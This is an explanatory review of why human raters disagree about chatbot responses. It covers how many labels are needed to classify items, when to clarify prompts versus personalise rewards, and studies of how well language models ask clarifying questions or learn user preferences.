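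The data would also need a "no preference" option, because raters who disagree about an ambiguous prompt can become indifferent once they know the user's intent. In Malaviya and colleagues' comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, ties rose from 4% to 18% of majority verdicts when raters saw context with the same responses. In their comparison of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, ties fell slightly. Without a tie option, raters who learned that both responses would serve the user might choose at random and keep disagreeing, and clarifying the prompt would appear not to have reduced disagreement.

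### How many labels does it take?

Saravanan and colleagues work out how much data would be enough to classify every item correctly. A developer picks one threshold for persistent disagreement, τ, and another for the share of answers that express no preference, α, then asks which side of each threshold an item falls on. Let Γ be the *margin*, the smallest distance between any item's true value and the relevant threshold. Let Q be the number of items and δ the accepted chance of getting at least one of them wrong. It is then sufficient to collect, for each item,

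- (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) pairs of repeat labels;
- (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) single labels;
- (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) labels with a "no preference" option.

For 100 items, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the logarithm in the formulas is about 9.39. Each item then needs 30,057 repeat pairs, 120,227 single labels and 1,879 labels with the extra option. The repeat pairs for one item would require more than eight times as many people as took part in Community Alignment. All 100 items together need about 18 million labels.

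The amount of data needed depends mainly on the margin, since halving it quadruples all three numbers. Adding items affects the number of labels needed per item much less. With 1,000 items instead of 100, each item would need about 37,400 repeat pairs.

These are worst-case guarantees. They hold for any mixture of raters, and they cover all the items at once, so they are larger than most studies would need. Two steps in the proof account for most of the excess in the number of repeats:

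- The proof requires each estimate to fall within half the margin of the true value, although any error smaller than the full margin would leave it on the correct side of the threshold. This multiplies the required number by four.
- The proof divides the allowed error in τ equally between the repeat labels and the single labels. On an evenly split item, the single labels contribute almost no error, so the division multiplies the number of repeats by another four.

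The requirement for single labels is also conservative, because it combines two worst cases that can't occur in the same item. Uncertainty about the vote share is greatest when raters split evenly, but its effect on τ is greatest when they are unanimous. The repeats also provide an estimate of the vote share, so a study can often do without separate single labels.

Saravanan and colleagues also give exact variances, which allow a more realistic calculation. The product of a rater's two labels has a variance of 1 − (τ + μ²)², where μ is the item's average label. For an evenly split item with a τ of 0.3, the variance is 0.91. Using a normal approximation, about 1,100 repeat pairs per item would give a 95% chance of estimating τ to within 0.1 on all 100 such items. This is far fewer than 30,057 but still impractical, because each item would need 1,100 people to judge it twice, and MultiPref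 had at most 227 raters.

A developer who can tolerate some mistakes needs less data. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could classify items reliably by adding up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels with a "no preference" option to 512 single labels. But they had set the true values well away from the thresholds, and the values for real items may be closer.

Pooling repeats across items solves most of the problem because the precision of the average τ depends on the total number of repeats. In the experiment with 80 raters, each item's original version gets only about eight repeat pairs. The 95% margin of error on τ for one item would be around 0.7, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. Together, the 800 pairs from all 100 items estimate the average τ to within about 0.07. Estimating τ that precisely for every item would take 800 pairs per item, or 80,000 in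 total.

If 20 raters judged each version of 100 items and votes typically split 75 to 25, the average change in disagreement after clarification would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Malaviya and colleagues used only three raters per condition, so their margin of error was at least 8 points for each pair of chatbots, about as large as the average fall in disagreement they found.

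These margins are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if each rater's labels were independent. Resampling whole raters and whole items would give more accurate margins. Adding raters also helps more than collecting more labels from the same 80 people, especially for estimating how much tastes vary in a population.

The experiment requires 12,000 first judgments and 1,200 repeats. Community Alignment's vendor set raters' pay at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each judgment took three minutes, including the question about the rater's own preference, the labels would cost about $18,000 to $59,000. At the lowest rate, the 18 million labels in the worst-case calculation would cost about $25 million.

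An average τ of 0.3 could mean that every item causes moderate lasting disagreement, or that a third of them cause a great deal and the rest very little. A mixed model can estimate how much items vary, and it can pull each item's uncertain estimate towards the average for similar prompts, such as requests for code or medical questions. Researchers who need a firm answer about particular items can collect a few hundred new labels on each of the ten that look most ambiguous. They shouldn't reuse the labels they used to choose those items, since some of the items will have looked ambiguous by chance.

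## When should one clarify the prompt, personalise the reward, or do neither?

Clarifying a prompt helps if a sentence about what the user wanted would change which response is better. Personalising the reward helps if the same raters keep disagreeing with each other on new prompts, including clear ones. When raters mostly contradict themselves, or would accept either response, a developer gains more from collecting extra labels or offering a tie button. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing between these remedies, but have tested them mainly on simulated data.

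### What each remedy could achieve

In the invented data from the crossed model, two raters disagree on 37.5% of items. Measured tastes contribute 5 percentage points of this disagreement, the remainder contributes 12.5, and occasion noise contributes 20.

| Remedy | Part of the disagreement it works on | Most it could deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the prompt | Lasting readings that follow no pattern | 12.5 points |
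| Personalise on the measured tastes | Taste by attribute | 5 points |
| Personalise on all lasting tastes | Taste by attribute and the remainder | 17.5 points |
| Make raters more consistent | Occasion noise | 20 points |
| Keep the disagreement as a distribution | None | 0 points |

Either clarifying or personalising might address the remaining disagreement, which may come from one-off readings, unmeasured tastes or both. Clarifying could remove more than 12.5 points, since the model counts some differences in reading as noise or taste. Raters would still disagree after personalising, but the disagreement would matter less because each person would get the response she prefers.

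Adding more raters doesn't change how often two of them disagree, but it makes the average label more reliable. Shared preferences account for 57% of the variance in the average label with four raters per item, and 84% with sixteen.

Developers can also record the disagreement without clarifying the prompt or personalising the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority votes predict a clear winner even on items that divide raters. They recommend training on all the labels and modelling each reward as a distribution. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a way to learn several reward functions, each of which yields a different chatbot, without knowing who gave which label. The method suits existing datasets, but without rater identities it can't show whether each user could keep one of the chatbots (World B) or the right one would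 change from prompt to prompt (World A).

### Rules for choosing a remedy

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from unclear guidelines or inattention, and signal, which arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs. Developers should remove the noise by fixing the task and keep the signal. Disagreement over a vague prompt fits neither category well, because the raters lack information but each of their readings is reasonable.

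Saravanan and colleagues turn their thresholds for α, the share of answers that express no preference, and τ, the persistent disagreement, into a more exact rule:

- if α is above its threshold, *query*, which means asking for more information or abstaining;
- if α is not above its threshold but τ is, *personalise*;
- if neither is above its threshold, *denoise*, which means averaging the disagreement away.

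They tested the rule only on simulated items, with both thresholds at 0.15. As their theorems imply, the rule did about as well as guessing when it had only anonymous labels, and worked reliably only when it had both repeat labels and a "no preference" option.

The rule also works badly for ambiguous prompts. Suppose, as before, that 60% of raters read the PostgreSQL prompt as a request for a terminal, and that each rater usually picks the response that fits their own reading. If raters keep their readings, τ is above 0.5 and α is zero, so the rule leads to personalising. If they read the prompt afresh each time, both τ and α are zero, so it leads to denoising. It leads to a query only if many raters notice both readings and press "no preference".

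Ghafouri and colleagues match remedies to four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real view | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve how the task elicits answers, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The measurement process fails, for example because the rater is confused | Fix the task or screen the raters |
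| Genuine preference | The rater has real values or tastes | Train on it, using methods that preserve differences |

Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that a stable misunderstanding can look like a genuine preference. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a consistency check, because each has a real preference about a different quality. They would clarify the question in this case and personalise the reward only if people's values differ. To tell the cases apart, they suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether a question works differently for different groups.

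Their evidence for the scheme is mostly diagnostic. Of the 44 PRISM cases they picked for inconsistency, only four were measurement artifacts and one was a genuine preference. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting labels this way produces a better reward model.

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes routing each item to "collect more annotators" or "preserve disagreement". Its model estimates the average preference and the spread of preferences separately, so a developer can tell an item with too few labels from one that divides people. On synthetic data with known answers, the model ranked items by their need for more labels substantially better than a standard method did. On a subset of HelpSteer3, it separated two estimates that the standard method tied together, and a preliminary simulation with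 held-out annotators routed items as expected. But neither route clarifies a prompt. More raters would confirm that the PostgreSQL prompt splits people 60 to 40, and the developer would then preserve the disagreement, even though adding one sentence to the prompt could settle it.

A developer could avoid these gaps by running the checks in a different order:

1. Show some raters the prompt with the user's intent added. If disagreement falls by much more than it does with irrelevant text, clarify.
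2. Otherwise, ask the same raters again later. If they contradict themselves about as often as they disagree with each other, collect more labels or offer a tie button.
3. If the disagreement lasts, check whether it carries over to other clear prompts. If it does, personalise.
4. Keep whatever is left as a distribution.

The check with added intent comes first because a developer can't use repeated ratings alone to distinguish a rater who reads the prompt differently each time from one who is guessing. The developer also needs to ask raters about their own preferences during this check. Testing every item would cost too much, so the developer would have to test samples from each kind of prompt, such as requests for code or medical advice. This order follows from the models of disagreement, but it still needs a trial on real preference data.

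### What the wrong remedy costs

Suppose the whole remainder in the invented data consists of one-off readings of prompts. A personalised model flexible enough to memorise each rater's leanings could explain 60% of the variance in labels on its training prompts, but at most 35% on new prompts, because people form new readings there. A shared reward could explain 25% on either set. Personalising would therefore appear to add 35 percentage points when measured on the training prompts, but would add at most 10 on new ones.

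The user may also get worse answers. If a rater chose the terminal response because of how she read the PostgreSQL prompt, a personalised reward might treat that choice as a preference for terse output, and she would then get a terse answer about hot pots. In Community Alignment, personalised models did well in training but gained nothing on held-out choices. This kind of error could explain that result, but so could fitting noise.

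The opposite mistake is to clarify prompts when people differ in taste, as in World B. Raters still disagree, the developer has paid for the rewriting, and if the chatbot also asks clarifying questions, users have spent time on answers that don't help.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) accounts for that time by subtracting 0.1 for each question. In its testbed, a scripted user has one object in mind, such as a particular jacket, and a model can either name an object or ask about an attribute. The principle is to ask only when the answer would change the result. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing the more common intent on the PostgreSQL prompt is worth 0.6 on average, while asking first is worth 0.9. If 95% of users meant the same thing, guessing would be worth 0.95 and would be better than asking. With this penalty, asking is better only if the guess would be wrong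 more than 10% of the time.

The answer to a question about taste, such as "Do you usually prefer short replies?", could improve every later reply, whereas the answer to "Do you want a terminal?" is useful only once. Spread over fifty prompts, the burden of asking about taste is only 0.002 per prompt. The question is therefore worth asking even if the answer improves each reply only slightly, provided that the taste carries over from one prompt to the next.

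### Collecting data and answering users

During data collection, developers can add a clarifying sentence to a vague prompt, but the original user is usually no longer available, so someone has to guess or invent the intent. If developers always add the most common intent, their data will no longer show what share of people meant something else. A chatbot that later receives the original prompt needs that figure to decide whether to ask what the user means. Developers would do better to keep the original prompt, several possible intents and an estimate of how common each one is. Rater guidelines are easier to fix, because one revision covers the whole dataset.

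A chatbot's user knows what she meant by her prompt and can answer questions about it. The chatbot has to guess, ask her or cover several readings in one reply. For the PostgreSQL prompt, it could print the terminal line and offer to introduce itself instead. Training on clarified prompts doesn't teach a model which of these to do, because a fully clarified prompt leaves nothing to ask about.

### How well do models ask?

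Without special training, language models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests that users had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, they might remove only the purpose from "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", or shorten it to "Help me work on this article". They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None asked a question in response to more than 11% of the vague requests.

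They then tried to make one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often. The table shows how often it asked before answering.

| Version of the model | Purpose removed | Purpose and details removed | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to ask questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the instruction, the model asked clarifying questions about as often on complete requests as on vague ones, so it was asking more without recognising what was missing. In training, another language model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answered them. Each question was scored on the information it recovered immediately and the quality of the final answers it led to, and the model learned to favour the highest-scoring questions at each point.

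These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated user always gives a clear answer to a relevant question, and the benchmark treats every vague request as a reason to ask, even if a sensible default would have satisfied most people. The skill also transferred only partly to AmbigQA, a separate set of ambiguous factual questions, where the trained Qwen model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%.

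Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured what happens when a model asks too many clarifying questions. One of their examples is "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", which could refer to the Portuguese player or the Brazilian one. A simulated user with a fixed intent answers the model's questions and corrects its wrong guesses. The table gives averages per conversation for GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA. Early questions get less weight in the count of irrelevant questions, because the model has little information then.

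| | No guidance | Told to ask when unsure | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 32% | 25% | 39% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions prevented about two-thirds of its wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of conversations. The model often asked about points the user had already settled, or asked her to confirm what it had correctly inferred. On a benchmark of chart requests, where the data table limits what a request could mean, the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 20% to 30%. Over-asking therefore seems to be worst on open-ended subjects.

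The revised instructions came from an automated review of 600 conversations. They produced the highest share of clean conversations on all three benchmarks, but Dutta and colleagues had drawn the 600 conversations from those same benchmarks. Every request in the tests was ambiguous, so the results also don't show how often the model would bother people whose requests were clear.

Simulated users can't get bored or careless. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people who got advice from an AI assistant on everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions first, and the other half got the advice directly. Each participant saw three pieces of advice, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief.

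Participants who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the advice and more often accepted it unchanged, including when it was wrong. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, an assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock herself and follow her answer, but still miss her one-week deadline for installation.

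The advice given after questions also used people's replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of better-fitting advice. Either way, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a question helped. A developer who treated each accepted answer as a preference label could reward chatbots for asking questions even when their answers contained more errors.

### Asking people about their tastes

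Models can also ask questions to personalise their answers. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) gave 21 models problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning, and simulated users with hidden preferences about things like jargon and empathy. The models could ask questions for up to five turns before answering. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29.0%), their answers suited the user worse than answers written with no attempt to personalise.

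One reason may be that the models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Models that asked more questions tended to fit their answers to users better, with a correlation of 0.445. A little information may be worse than none if the model rewrites parts of an answer that already suited the user.

Personalising also reduced accuracy. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% when they received the user's full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask for the preferences. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from having to ask for them. The losses were largest in mathematics, while accuracy on some social reasoning tasks rose. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

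Li and colleagues assign preferences separately for each problem because people want different things in different situations. In their example, Alice wants technical terms when she studies for a medical exam and plain language when she has a medical emergency herself. A single answer about whether she likes jargon would be wrong in one of these situations. If the prompt said why she was asking, a profile of her preferences would be unnecessary.

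### When a person's usual reading can be reused

If someone has a habitual way of reading vague requests, a system could learn it once and stop asking. Pitis and colleagues' model of intent shows how this differs from learning a taste. Let P_j(i | x) be the probability that person j has intent i when she writes prompt x, and let u_j(i, A) be how much she values response A given that intent. Then

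value of A to person j = Σ_i P_j(i | x) u_j(i, A).

Clarifying the prompt puts all the probability on one intent. Personalising the reward to someone's tastes changes u_j. A system that learns what someone usually means by her words changes only P_j and can keep the same u for everyone.

Suppose 60% of all users who type the PostgreSQL prompt want a terminal, but 95% of those who usually mean their words literally want one. If a question is worth asking only when it raises the chance of a correct interpretation by more than 10 percentage points, a chatbot should ask a stranger but simply answer a user it knows to be literal-minded. Knowing users' habits could save many questions if most people interpret words consistently. In the Leuven study, one question would have been enough for the 79% of students who nearly always took "some" the same way. But the students were interpreting other people's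 sentences, so a chatbot could use such a habit only if people mean by a word what they take others to mean by it.

The system should also store the habit as information about what the user means by an ambiguous prompt. If it recorded a general preference for short answers instead, it would shorten answers to clear questions too.

Preferences that a system has learned can go out of date, because people change. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed people 500 conversations in five languages and had them choose between replies that handled a remembered preference differently. When the user had stated the preference and nothing contradicted it, 90.4% of choices went to the reply that acted on it. When the evidence was unclear, for instance because a user who liked savoury food had started visiting bakeries, only 8.5% did.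 Most of the other choices were split almost evenly among replies that checked the preference, asked an open question or offered options. People may also differ in whether they like to be asked.

Dey and colleagues tested eight models, which acted mainly on the user's old preference in 59% of replies to unclear cases, and in 52% even after the user had changed her mind. The models could usually pick a suitable reply from a list, so they seem to have detected the problem without acting on it. Instructions on how to handle each case didn't reliably help. Training did, but for unfamiliar users and styles it closed only about a third of the gap in how acceptable the replies were.

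### Whom do raters speak for?

The right remedy also depends on whether a label is supposed to reflect the preferences of the person who wrote the prompt or the rater's own. In the first case, a rater who reads the prompt differently from its writer has made a mistake, even if the reading is reasonable. In the second, raters' own tastes count, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

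Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- *Extension*: raters apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for.
- *Evidence*: raters help to establish something, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive.
- *Authority*: raters represent the public and are entitled to decide, like a small legislature.

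OpenAI's researchers took the first approach with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with their judgments.

A rater who stands in for a user is closest to the evidence role. The person who wrote the PostgreSQL prompt meant one thing, and the majority's guess at it is probably the best available. But the 60–40 split is also evidence about what future users will mean by the same words, and a majority vote discards it. Developers therefore have reason to keep a minority reading even if they think it was wrong about the original user.

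Raters who speak for themselves need different treatment. Coyne argues that measures of agreement are inappropriate when raters represent a population, because a varied population should disagree. Removing raters who often dissent would exclude the people whose tastes the developer wanted to learn about. But hired crowdworkers have no obvious right to decide what other people's chatbots say. Coyne thinks raters gain that authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be guided by them. Personalisation reduces this problem, because one rater's preference for short answers then needn't affect what anyone else receives.

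Instructions often leave it unclear whether raters should apply their own standards or someone else's. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, which could mean by the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree. If so, a developer could remove some disagreement by telling raters whether to choose for the user, the company or themselves. Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters but reports none.

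Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for different qualities, with experts judging facts and representative panels judging political questions. Developers would mostly decide style, since they have a stake in how their product's answers read. In the necklace example, the company could then decide how long the answer should be or let each user choose.

### The case for personalising, and against

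Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, would give that choice to the user. Gârbacea's central argument is that a shared reward serves an average person who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a shared reward favours directness for everyone. The problem grows with the number of preferences. If there were five independent preferences, each split 60 to 40, a chatbot that always followed the majority would suit only 8% of people on all five.

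Gârbacea argues that it is appropriate for developers to personalise style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. Personalisation on politically or emotionally sensitive subjects needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Accuracy and safety should be the same for everyone.

One objection to personalisation is that current chatbots already satisfy most people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users can't know what they are missing, which is true but doesn't show that they are missing much. In Community Alignment, a personal reward predicted choices no better than a shared one. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text generation. But on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) the best model was less than 76% accurate, and in *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) a small language model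 with a description of the user did no better than chance.

Critics also say that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that some are stable and that the rest need better modelling. The second claim is weak, because no model can learn a stable preference from choices that don't reflect one.

Computing power seems a smaller obstacle to personalisation than collecting enough choices from each user. Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of small user-specific add-ons from one graphics processor. Another worry is that people would lose shared standards if every chatbot behaved differently. Gârbacea proposes personalising only within fixed limits, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that such limits are hard to enforce. Their simulated users asked for changes in explanation and tone, but the models also solved fewer problems.

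The most serious objections to personalisation concern the power it gives a system over its users. A system that has learned which arguments move a person can manipulate her, and it may infer her politics or health from harmless-looking preferences. It could also keep confirming her current views until she stops reconsidering them. Gârbacea accepts these risks and replies that a single shared style also influences people, by making them more alike. A shared style can't, however, target one person's weaknesses.

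A clarifying question raises fewer of these concerns, because the chatbot can discard the answer when the conversation ends. This is a reason to prefer a question when it would improve the reply as much as a stored profile would.
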